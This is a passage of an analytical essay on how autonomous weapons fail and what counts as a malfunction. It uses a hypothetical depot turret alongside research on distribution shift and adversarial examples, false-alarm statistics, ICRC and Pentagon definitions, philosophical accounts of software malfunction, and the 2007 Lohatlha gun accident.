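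Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a military example of distribution shift. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the account of Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A squad of marines walked around in front of a robot's sensor for six days so that engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day, all eight marines managed to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres (WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023), a university's account of the book, says yards), two crept up under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

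This account is an official's recollection, not a published experiment, and six days of walking provides very little training data. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what such systems could do by 2023. Still, the marines had no access to the software and no special equipment, and only had to guess what the engineers had left out. Because of their trick, the sensor failed to detect people who were there, which is the opposite of the error at the depot.

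### The turtle and the rifle

An attacker who has access to the software can be more precise. They can keep the parameters set in training fixed and adjust the picture instead, changing each pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the score of a chosen wrong label. The altered picture often looks unchanged to a person.

Early versions of this trick tended to fail when the camera moved. Athalye and colleagues solved this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). They adjusted the colours on a model turtle so that the image classifier Inception-v3 gave "rifle" a high score on average across many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. Then they 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times. Inception-v3 labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, a turtle in two, and something else in 16. It correctly identified a printed turtle in ordinary colours.

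The researchers had the classifier's parameters, which an enemy normally would not. But the depot turret's maker has put the same parameters into forty guns, so a thief who steals one has the parameters for all of them. He could then look for a jacket pattern that lowers his own score or raises somebody else's. RCRC Conference (2022), a report for the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, lists such countermeasures among the weaknesses of image recognition, which it also calls "brittle".

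The old man had altered nothing, so deliberate manipulation can't explain his death. The turtle is relevant to his case because it shows that the classifier's rifle labels match human judgement on ordinary pictures but can differ wildly from it elsewhere. Scharre draws the same lesson from a 2015 experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in which networks labelled patterns that looked like static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. He says some mistakes are inevitable, but he is troubled that these were so unlike human mistakes that people could not predict them. The experiment also undermines the depot turret's threshold. A score of 0.97 does not mean there is a 97 per cent probability that the man has a rifle, and requiring at least 0.9 removes only the mistakes with lower scores.

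These networks are old and learned mostly from everyday photographs, and newer networks trained on much larger collections do better on many such tests. The percentages are therefore not estimates for a gun on sale in 2026. But engineers still train classifiers by lowering an average penalty over a finite collection of examples, and that is the part of training that matters here.

### Why half the alarms can be false

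A low error rate can mislead even when conditions do not change. Suppose that one in every thousand people who approach the depot is hostile. The turret detects 99 per cent of them, and it mistakes 0.1 per cent of harmless people for armed ones, the same rate as in the maker's tests. In a million approaches, it raises the alarm for 990 of the 1,000 hostile people and 999 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Slightly more than half of its 1,989 alarms are therefore false.

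In general, if a share *h* of visitors is hostile, the turret detects a share *d* of them, and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are false is

*f*(1 − *h*) / [*f*(1 − *h*) + *dh*].

The share of false alarms in this formula depends mostly on *h*, the proportion of visitors who are hostile, which the maker does not control. About 9 per cent of alarms are false at a depot where one visitor in a hundred is hostile, rising to about 91 per cent where one in ten thousand is. Improving detection to 100 per cent would barely change these figures.

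An alarm alone doesn't make it fire, since the turret's other conditions must also hold and the operator can step in. One of those conditions is a high score for twenty frames in a row. These frames show the same man with the same stick from almost the same angle, so a classifier that gets the first one wrong will probably get the rest wrong as well. If each frame were instead an independent test with an error rate of one in a thousand, twenty errors in a row would practically never happen.

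Scharre reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system fired in 11 engagements and shot down friendly aircraft in two of them, or 18 per cent. Sixty batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A Pentagon advisory board noted that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure could cause such deaths. Eleven engagements are too few for a reliable percentage, but the example illustrates how failures that are rare per observation can make up a large share of engagements. It is not evidence about learned perception.

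### How many tests would be enough

The obvious remedy is a much lower error rate, which the maker would have to demonstrate. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any *p* that would make an error-free run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so after *n* trials without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.

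To show that the turret mistakes fewer than one harmless person in 100,000, the maker needs about 300,000 trials without a single error. If one error turns up, the number rises to about 474,000. A hundred volunteers who each walk up to the gun twenty times a day would need 150 days to complete 300,000 trials. Even then, the trials would hardly be independent, because they would all come from the same hundred people and their ways of walking. If the engineers retrain the classifier afterwards, they have a new function and must start counting again.

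By 2016, Google's self-driving cars had driven more than two million kilometres on real roads, and the company said it still needed considerably more testing before production. UNIDIR found it hard to imagine an equivalent testing programme for a weapon that chooses targets.

Distribution shift removes the 3/*n* guarantee entirely, because the derivation treats *p* as a single fixed number. In fact, *p* is an average over kinds of visitor, weighted by how often each kind turns up. Suppose the classifier mistakes half of all people with walking sticks for riflemen, but only one test approach in a million involves a stick. A run of 300,000 trials will most likely include no sticks. If nothing else goes wrong, the maker can honestly certify a rate below one in 100,000. At a depot where one visitor in fifty walks with a stick, the actual rate is at least one in a hundred, a thousand times the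 certified limit.

More trials on the test range would not fix this. The testers would have to sample the people who come to the fence, in both summer and winter, and sample again when that population changes, for example when a retirement home opens nearby. Otherwise the buyer has to restrict the gun to places that resemble the test range.

### One mistake in forty guns

Floridi and colleagues argue that when all copies share a design error, no single copy malfunctions. Scharre uses shared errors to measure danger. He argues that one soldier's mistake can kill many people, but because people are idiosyncratic, thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake. Copies of a weapon will all make the same mistake, so a military has to add up the harm they could do at once.

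He uses *damage potential* to mean the harm a weapon can do before somebody corrects it. This depends on the weapon's destructiveness, rate of fire, ammunition and range, and on how long people need to notice and react. He compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its operators must aim it at a known or likely target. The Harpy, a flying munition, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty targeting software, the Harpy would have far more opportunities to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could attack one wrong target after another until it had fired them all.

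By this measure, a single depot turret poses fairly little danger because it stands still, covers a few hundred metres and has an operator. The forty together are more dangerous because any of them could repeat the mistake at another depot while the maker was still trying to work out why the first man died.

Scharre's contrast leaves out that a shared flaw can be easier to fix. Once the maker understands the mistake with the stick, one update can correct it in all forty guns, which isn't possible with tired sentries. But someone has to discover the flaw first, and with learned perception that may well happen only when the flaw causes a death.

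UNIDIR's argument is about organisations as much as software. It builds on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex (their parts interact in ways nobody planned) and tightly coupled (one failure leads to the next with no slack in between). Perrow's standard example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve in the emergency cooling system had been left shut, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The operators took eight minutes to discover the shut valve, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover another that had stuck open.

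UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled too, and thinks a learned network adds hidden interactions. UNIDIR doubts that a human partner solves the problem, because the partner must step in when he least understands what the machine is doing. The depot's operator has eight screens and ten seconds, and the box on the screen is already labelled "person with rifle". UNIDIR calls excessive trust in such output *automation bias*.

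Other researchers are more optimistic about hazardous technology. They point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have few accidents because the organisations that run them are preoccupied with failure. UNIDIR doubts that this culture can protect people from a weapon that operates largely out of its crew's sight.

Perrow's theory is limited as a guide to policy because "inevitable over a long enough time" is not a rate, so a buyer can't tell whether to expect an accident every year or every century. The theory also fits a network of linked weapons better than one gun on a post. Conventional software can also fail in unexpected ways. Scharre recalls eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when the aircraft crossed the international date line, an interaction that testing had not revealed. The third group's claim is best put as one of degree. A programmer who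 suspected trouble with the date line could have looked for it in the code, but an engineer who suspected trouble with sticks would have had to test the system with sticks.

### Whether a human guard would do better

Defenders of automated weapons reply that people also shoot the wrong person, and Scharre and UNIDIR both accept this. The fair comparison for the depot turret is a frightened nineteen-year-old on night duty rather than a perfect guard. The same false-alarm calculation applies to him.

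Machines have largely caught up with people at simply recognizing objects. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues tested 90 people and about fifty networks on distorted pictures, such as blurred images and silhouettes. Over about 85,000 trials, the people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among everyday categories. The best networks, which had learned from very large collections of images, did better than the people on most of the sets of pictures, but they still tended to misclassify different pictures than the people did. This supports both sides, because a classifier can make fewer mistakes than a person while its mistakes can remain harder for people to anticipate.

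Unlike the people in the experiment, a guard at a depot at night has more than a fifth of a second to decide, and he can shout again, shine a torch or walk over. He can also ask whether the alarm makes sense. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five, and he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. The depot turret's classifier can only choose among four labels, and it cannot take into account that an eighty-year-old is unlikely to be an armed raider.

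To settle the matter, a trial would have to put guards and turrets in front of the same visitors in the same weather and count the mistakes. If the turrets wrongly shot half as many people as the guards did, somebody who cared only about the number of deaths should prefer the turrets, however strange their errors looked. The one remaining objection based on unexpected failure would be distribution shift, because the count would hold only for visitors like those in the trial.

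### The argument from unreliability in 2026

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues for a treaty largely on the grounds that autonomous weapons are unpredictable. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general described machine-learning algorithms as "fundamentally unpredictable software", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). That description is too strong for a classifier whose weights are fixed, and Scharre had already called it a common misunderstanding. He wrote that complex systems may behave predictably under most conditions, but nobody can verify how they behave under all of them.

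The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained", such as a weapon that keeps learning after it is switched on. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president repeated the call for a ban in August 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) summarises their call as covering weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force.

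Whether such a ban would cover the depot turret depends on what "sufficiently" means. The maker could foresee deaths like the old man's, because it knew the classifier would mistake about one unarmed person in a thousand for an armed one, but nobody foresaw the stick. If a known error rate is enough, the ban would not cover the turret, at least in places similar to those where the maker tested it. The ICRC seems to want more, because it says commanders must assess in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful.

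The question may not matter for this particular gun, because the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes to ban any autonomous weapon that the presence of a person can trigger. The ICRC is concerned about wounded and surrendering fighters as well as misperception. The raider had his hands up when he was killed, even though the classifier had labelled him correctly.

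The working paper defends draft rules for weapons that would stay legal. These rules require testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and target selection that is "adequately predictable and reliable". The testing requirement addresses distribution shift. The reliability requirement doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so it is unclear how many thousand trials a maker must run.

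The ICRC distinguishes between types of automated weapons. Its guidance notes that air-defence systems generally use simple written rules, but the ICRC worries about the trend towards adding complex AI. According to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that the risks of missile defence on warships were relatively limited because missiles have identifiable signatures and the ships are on the high seas. In effect, he was describing a setting with little distribution shift.

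Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* reports that Gisel also pointed to recent tests in which AI agents behaved in ways their creators did not expect, and that he asked people to imagine such agents inside a weapon. The comparison is loose, since an agent that plans its own actions can go wrong in many more ways than a classifier that chooses among four labels. Gisel spoke during UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, where more than 120 countries agreed to keep discussing regulation for another two years, according to The News' *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*.

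A company that sells AI to the American military has also made this argument. Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, insisted that its suppliers permit "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, one of which was fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company refused to allow this use because the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not reject such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might prove critical for national defence. He also said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable.

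The Pentagon did not dispute the claim about reliability in the response quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military himself, which is a complaint about who should decide. Amodei offered no error rates, and he was writing about large general-purpose models, which are much harder to test than a classifier with one fixed task. The maker of the depot turret could at least test it at the fence where it will stand and count its mistakes.

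## What standard a failure is judged against

The two sides of this dispute mostly use different standards for what counts as a mistake. People who say the turret did only what it was programmed to do compare its behaviour with its code, while those who say it malfunctioned usually compare it with what its owners wanted. Both can be right about the depot turret, because its software scored the old man's walking stick exactly as its parameters required, and nobody at the depot wanted him dead.

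Floridi and colleagues say that an artefact's specification and design together determine whether its behaviour is correct. They trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intended and the purpose a user sees in the artefact. One of their examples is a program that calculates factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24). Its specification is "to obtain the factorial of an integer". Its algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise returns the input multiplied by the factorial of the next lower integer.

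If the designer had mistakenly added at that step instead of multiplying, the program would return 11 for an input of 4. The code would match the algorithm, but the algorithm would violate the specification. Even the correct version has problems that Floridi and colleagues do not discuss. It gives a wrong answer for 21, because the factorial of 21 has 20 digits and the code can store at most 19. The algorithm is fine, but the code can't carry it out. If a user types −1, the program tries to compute the factorial of −2, then of −3, and normally continues until it runs out of memory. Negative numbers have no factorial, and the specification doesn't cover them, but the user would surely have preferred an error message.

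### The four incidents under four standards

The depot turret can be judged in the same way. Suppose its specification requires it to fire only at a person with a rifle who is inside the fence and has not moved away within ten seconds of a warning. The table compares the behaviour of the whole turret, including its hardware, with each standard.

| Incident | Code | Design | Specification | Purpose |
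|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared pin kills a guard | Departs: the gun did not hold the angle the code commanded | Departs | Departs | Departs |
| Reversed comparison kills a hunter | Conforms | Departs: the plan was to test for "greater than" | Departs: the hunter had moved away | Departs |
| Surrendering raider | Conforms | Conforms | Conforms: surrender is not mentioned | Departs |
| Old man with a walking stick | Conforms | Depends on what a classifier's design is | Depends on whether it forbids such mistakes or limits their rate | Departs |

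The table contains one malfunction if the word means only a departure from the code, but four if it means a departure from the purpose. People who use different definitions could still agree about every fact in every incident.

Neither a weapon's code nor its purpose is a satisfactory standard alone. Any program running on sound hardware conforms to its code, so a weapon programmed to shoot everyone would not count as failing by that standard. If the standard is purpose, even an excellent gun fails whenever a gust of wind carries a bullet into a bystander.

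Once the standard is fixed, little is left to dispute in the first three rows, and both open questions concern the old man. Floridi and colleagues would judge the hunter's case by the finished code, but they would not deny that a programmer had departed from the plan.

Whether the gun violated its specification depends on what the specification says. If it forbids firing at unarmed people, the gun violated it. If it allows the classifier to mistake one unarmed person in a thousand for an armed one, a single death cannot show a violation, and mistakes would have to be counted over many visitors. Four mistakes among a thousand unarmed visitors would be good evidence of a violation, because a classifier that met the limit would make four or more only about 2 per cent of the time.

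The question about the design is harder because nobody wrote the classifier's parameters. A more basic objection to the first column is that it assumes the code determines what a machine does when it works properly.

### Whether the program settles what the machine does

De Haas and Houkes reconstruct and reject the argument that software cannot malfunction. According to that argument, whenever a digital device disappoints its users, either the hardware has failed or the design contains an error. The argument depends on the idea of "implementation", roughly the step from a design to a working thing. A factory can make a screwdriver that doesn't match its design, but if software has no comparable step, every fault outside the hardware must already be in the design. Software engineers would then have more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts.

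De Haas and Houkes find two presuppositions behind this. *Complete control* is the assumption that engineers, through their software, fully control a machine's behaviour. *Self-containedness* is the assumption that the software is complete, so that it alone determines what the machine will do. They find both throughout the literature on software engineering and consider neither tenable.

They reject complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. Entropic Thoughts gives a rough rule that programmers introduce one bug for every 10 to 100 lines of code, with weapons software nearer to one in 100. By that rule, a turret program of 100,000 lines would start with about 1,000 bugs. If reviews and tests removed 99 per cent of them, about ten would remain, and the engineers would not know where they were.

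Even if the maker sealed all forty turrets, with the same chips and program and no updates or network connection, engineers couldn't find every fault in the program. It would be unfair to assume that they could have prevented every death. But any fault they missed would be in all forty copies from the first day. A defender of the argument can therefore concede that the engineers lack complete control and still maintain that no copy is worse than another. The objection weakens the claim about responsibility more than the claim about malfunction.

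Self-containedness matters more for malfunction. De Haas and Houkes point out that many people's activities now come between writing a program and running it, so its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. This seems to have happened at Knight Capital, an American trading firm and one of the cases in Entropic Thoughts. In 2012 the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes after somebody switched on a new feature. A failed installation had left old code on one of its servers, and the same switch activated it, so that server behaved differently from the others even though its chips were sound.

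The other side replies that the odd server was running a different program. On this view, it had a good copy of the old program rather than a bad copy of the new one, and the people who installed it made the mistake.

Sealing the turrets rules out a failed update, but it doesn't remove every difference between them. Each turret needs its fence's coordinates to detect whether a person is inside, and an installer has to enter them at each depot. Suppose one installer types a wrong digit and the boundary now includes a public footpath. That turret is more dangerous than the other thirty-nine, although its hardware is sound and the maker's design is correct. The defender can answer that the coordinates are part of the program, so this turret has a different design from the others. But then any two copies that differ would count as copies of different programs, and no observation could ever show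 one copy of a program to be worse than another.

Rounding is a smaller source of variation. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Some chips that run classifiers add numbers in whatever order the parts of the calculation finish, so a score very close to the 0.9 threshold could fall on either side of it on different runs. The old man's score of 0.97 was too high for this to matter. A defender would add that the engineers chose to use such a chip.

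If every turret also had identical settings and added its numbers in a fixed order, its software would be about as self-contained as software can be, and the claim that copies cannot differ would hold up well. The claim is much weaker for a weapon that receives updates or depends on other computers.

In a notice about their article, Understanding Software's *Publication* (2025), de Haas and Houkes add that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed, and who, if anyone, could have anticipated it. For the sealed turret, it is fairly easy to say what failed, since the classifier gave the wrong label, but it is still hard to say who, if anyone, could have anticipated that.

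De Haas has since defended a different standard in *An intentionalist understanding of software functions* (2026). According to the summary on PhilPeople, an index of philosophers' work, he wants to extend to software the theory that an object's function is the effect its designer intended it to have on its environment. By that standard, the program that adds instead of multiplying fails because its designer intended it to multiply. Floridi and colleagues could accept this, but would still say that every copy inherited the failure from the design.

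### What the user has reason to do

Franssen, a philosopher of technology, judges artefacts from the user's side. Under his 2006 definition, calling something a malfunctioning turret means that it has certain features and that these give somebody a reason not to use it as a turret. A whole model can malfunction, because it does not matter whether other copies have the same features. A depot manager who wants to stop raiders without harming anyone else has a reason not to use turret seventeen, which has a broken pin, and a reason not to use any of the forty turrets after dark, when the reversed comparison takes effect.

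This definition seems close to what an ordinary person means by the word, and it focuses on the decision the manager has to make. But it is very broad. Floridi and colleagues observed that a car which pollutes too much would count as malfunctioning, because the pollution is a reason not to drive it. A turret's noise or electricity bill might also be a reason not to use it.

The definition also makes malfunction depend on who is using the turret and where. If its classifier mistakes walking sticks for rifles, the manager of a depot near a retirement home has a strong reason not to use it, but the manager of a remote desert base has hardly any. The same turret would therefore malfunction at the depot and work properly at the base. Someone who thinks malfunction depends only on the machine will find this hard to accept.

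The other side can also appeal to a distinction in everyday speech. Franssen himself notes that people talk of "poor corkscrews" and of "malfunctioning TV sets". A corkscrew with a badly shaped handle is a poor one, but few people would say it was malfunctioning. By the same reasoning, all forty guns would be poor turrets that were working normally, and the manager would still have the same reason not to switch them on.

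Doug Slater, a software engineer, objected to Entropic Thoughts' essay in January 2026 by comparing software to a bridge that collapsed as designed. A bridge's steel obeys the laws of physics even if an engineer miscalculated the loads. If the bridge falls because the plans were wrong, people still say it failed, and it would be odd to tell the families of the dead that it had behaved exactly as designed.

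This is persuasive as a point about language, since ordinary English doesn't restrict "failure" to departures from a design. But the comparison supports Entropic Thoughts more than it first appears to. The essay treats a failure as an event, and a collapse is an event because beams that were whole broke. The turret's classifier was the same before and after the old man's death. A closer comparison would be a bridge that is still standing but is too low for the lorries on the road beneath it. People might well call that bridge a mistake, but probably not a failure.

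Real collapses also seldom have a single cause. A cargo ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in March 2024. *Was Baltimore’s bridge collapse the fault of the cargo ship* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported that experts blamed both the shipping industry and the country's infrastructure. Saying that the bridge failed did not settle how much the ship was to blame.

### What counts as a classifier's design

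The question about the design in the old man's row of the table is still open. In software that learned from examples, "design" could mean the architecture, the training objective, the data or the parameters, and each meaning gives a different answer.

A model's architecture is the form of its mathematical formula before training sets the parameter values. Entropic Thoughts blamed the architecture for a language model's mistake. The turret's architecture allowed its mistake but can't fully explain it, because the same formula with other parameter values might have labelled the stick correctly.

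The classifier was trained to keep its average penalty low. Its answer was bad by that measure, but a classifier can still meet the objective if its bad answers are rare.

The labelled pictures used to train a classifier specify by example what it should do. Suppose the classifier labels a man carrying a stick as armed. If five of the training pictures show men with sticks and have the label "person without weapon", the classifier departed from its examples. If none of them shows a stick, the only guide they provide to the correct answer is the general meaning of the labels.

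The last candidate for the standard is the classifier's parameters, and the classifier cannot depart from them. Treating a trained classifier as an ordinary program, as in the argument in the style of Floridi and colleagues, relies on this standard.

The engineers chose the architecture, the objective and the data, which together form a recipe for training. The recipe doesn't fix the parameters, because training starts from random values and usually ends with different ones each time. Suppose the engineers follow the recipe ten times. Nine of the resulting classifiers recognise the stick as harmless, but the tenth doesn't, and the maker happens to install that one in all its guns. If the parameters are the design, the maker picked a bad design out of ten. If the recipe is the design, the classifiers are ten products of one design, and the tenth is dysfunctional because it is less reliable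 than the others. Floridi and colleagues thought dysfunction was impossible for software.

They could reply that the recipe is more like a factory's tooling and that the software begins with the finished parameters. But a design is normally a plan that somebody has, and nobody planned the parameters, so the recipe seems closer to a design. This doesn't automatically favour those who say the gun malfunctioned. The maker could train the classifier ten more times and show each version the picture of the old man. If all ten called the stick a rifle, the fault would lie in the recipe, and it would be a design error.

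### An experiment that both sides can use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues studied the tiny changes to a picture that make a network label it wrongly. Many researchers had treated these errors as glitches in the network. Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the changes contained patterns that help to identify objects but that people cannot see.

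"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment with a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog, for example, very slightly until a trained network labelled it a cat, then changed its official label to "cat". After they had done this to the whole collection, a person would see ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

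When Ilyas and colleagues had picked the new labels at random, the new network labelled about 63 per cent of the normal photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 95 per cent for a network trained on the original collection. If the tiny changes had been mere glitches, it should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In a harder version, the researchers always moved each photograph to the next category on the list, so that anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still got about 44 per cent right.

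Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the patterns were real features of the data. They call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label on average, and *robust* if it remains useful after someone makes the most damaging small change possible to the picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not.

Those who say that a machine does only what people made it do can point out that the network did what its training objective rewarded. On this account, its surprising errors came from people's choices about the data and the objective. The third group can point out that people could not see the patterns the network relied on, so they could not have predicted its errors by looking at the pictures. These conclusions are compatible, and the experiment cannot show which standard should define "malfunction". The experiment also differs from the case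 of the walking stick, which anyone can see, because it involved deliberate alterations and patterns invisible to people.

Later work limits the result. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fooled one network but not others. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal pictures, so some errors are quirks of a single network. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li and colleagues found that the invisible patterns were of little use to networks trained by methods other than ordinary training with labels, which suggests that the patterns depend on the training method as well as the data.

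If the mistake about the stick came from a pattern in the data, most of the ten retrained classifiers should repeat it, and it is an error in the training recipe. If it was a quirk of one network, most should classify the stick correctly, and the maker installed the product of a bad training run. The experiment with rotated school buses gives some reason to expect shared mistakes, because both networks trained on the same pictures mostly misclassified the same poses.

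### The Pentagon's definitions

The glossary in the 2012 edition of the American directive on autonomous weapons defines a "failure" as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". The "or" in the quoted phrase makes intent and design separate standards, so a gun that follows its design perfectly can still fail if it does something its owners did not intend. All four of the depot incidents could count as failures under this definition.

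The directive lists malfunctions as only one cause of failure. The 2023 edition, as Human Rights Watch quotes it, lists them separately from human error and software problems. The sheared pin fits under malfunctions, and the reversed comparison fits under human error or software problems. The directive's use of "malfunction" is close to that of Floridi and colleagues, though its idea of failure is much wider.

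An "unintended engagement" is judged against what the operators intended. The 2012 wording, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers harm to anyone or anything that operators "did not intend to be the targets". It also covers unacceptable collateral damage, meaning more than is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

The guard at the gate is a clear case. The old man's case is less clear than it looks, because the operator may have seen a box labelled "person with rifle" and deliberately let the turret fire. If so, the operator did in one sense intend to target him. The definition is useful only if it refers to the kind of person the operator meant to attack, which was an armed raider. The surrendering raider is a harder case because he was that kind of person until he raised his hands. Whether shooting him counts as a failure depends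 on whether the operator's intention already excluded people who surrender.

In the 2023 edition, the Department of Defense also requires weapons to "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments". The depot turret could arguably meet this standard and still kill the old man, since its maker anticipated an error rate of one in a thousand. But the same edition requires a weapon to complete its engagements consistently with the intentions of commanders and operators, or else to stop or ask an operator for more input. The turret could do neither, because its software gave no sign that anything was wrong.

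The directive also treats specifications for learned software separately. One under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For the parts that do, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer has to issue guidance on what requirements and testability mean. Somebody therefore still has to decide whether the turret's specification should forbid mistakes about unarmed people or set a maximum rate for such mistakes.

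These definitions may change. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update. That period ended on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new edition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the memorandum also requires a review every year.

The debate about the update has focused on which weapons the directive should cover. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over rewriting them completely. CSIS wants "autonomous weapon system" to include software that selects targets and directs other weapons, even if it is not inside any of them. Under that proposal, a program that controlled all forty depot guns from one computer would itself be a weapon system. A single mistake about a walking stick would then be a failure of one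 weapon, however many guns fired because of it.

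## What investigators found in recorded accidents

The four depot incidents are hypothetical, so each has one fault in a known place. Investigators of real accidents start from wreckage, witnesses and whatever the machine recorded, and they often find several faults. Four accidents between 1991 and 2026 left enough public evidence to test the rival views. They involve an anti-aircraft gun, American Patriot missile batteries in two wars, and a Russian attack drone. None exactly matches the depot turret, and only the drone may have used learned perception to choose a target.

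### A broken gun at Lohatlha, 2007

On 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns in a line, 20 metres apart, were firing north at ground targets up to two kilometres away at the South African army's training centre at Lohatlha. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that this was a very normal drill (Mail & Guardian, *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs*, 2007). The repaired gun then swung left until it pointed along the line, and its shells killed nine soldiers.

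Accounts of the burst differ. Lekota said that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That would be 7,200 to 9,600 rounds a minute, far more than the Phalanx's 4,500, so either the number or the time must be wrong. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives eight shells in two seconds, or 240 a minute, which is at least plausible. The safest summary is that the gun fired between eight and twenty shells in about two seconds. The first reports gave 14 soldiers seriously injured, while Lekota and later reports gave 15 injured.

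Because the gun was computerised, people quickly suspected its software. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on air-defence upgrades in the 1990s, told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he couldn't believe the fault was purely mechanical. He said he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials, and that it had knocked down the steel poles and rope put up to restrain it. He had also heard that the manufacturer, Oerlikon, had warned that this model was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa automated the guns anyway, under an arms embargo and without Oerlikon's help.

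The official inquiry found no software fault. In January 2008 Lekota announced that a part had broken on gun 124 at the point where the hand motor's selector lever connected to the gearbox that turns the gun sideways. The police also investigated, and Engelbrecht reports that both inquiries blamed a "mechanical error" and ruled out negligence. A technical committee learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. Lekota said the manufacturer had never reported this to South Africa.

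So far this resembles the case of turret seventeen, whose steel pin sheared while its software sent the correct angle. The fault was in the physical machine, the lowest of the five layers, and every side in the dispute would call it a malfunction. But Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that ten of the South African army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, which complicates the comparison.

One broken pin in forty guns would probably be a bad pin, but pins broke in 21 per cent of the guns, so they were probably too weak or poorly maintained. According to Lekota, the manufacturer had not told the army what maintenance they needed. The board of inquiry recommended redesigning the gun, and the trade site Army Technology later called the cause a "design flaw". A gun with a sheared pin dysfunctioned in Floridi and colleagues' sense, because it was worse than one with a sound pin. The model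 also seems to have had a design error. Both can be true, so finding that an accident was "mechanical" rules out a software fault but not a design error.

After the inquiry, Young made a different complaint, that the gun had apparently lacked end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside a set arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic systems if it starts to. He was sure this was negligence. The inquiry disagreed, and Young had not seen all its evidence, but his engineering point is still a good one. The guns were in manual mode that day, with each barrel clamped on its target, and Lekota mentioned computerised limits on movement only for the electric mode. Once the clamp or its linkage no longer held the gun, an end-stop could have kept it from pointing at the next crew. The steel stop proposed earlier for the depot turret would do the same job.

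The gun was in manual mode, so no software was choosing targets when the soldiers died. The accident is therefore weak evidence about whether an autonomous weapon can make a mistake of its own. Its main lesson is that software isn't necessarily at fault just because a gun has it. Press accounts identify the broken part but not the force that swung the gun. Without the committee's evidence, outsiders can't check how it ruled out the motor drive and its controls.

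### The Patriot's clock at Dhahran, 1991

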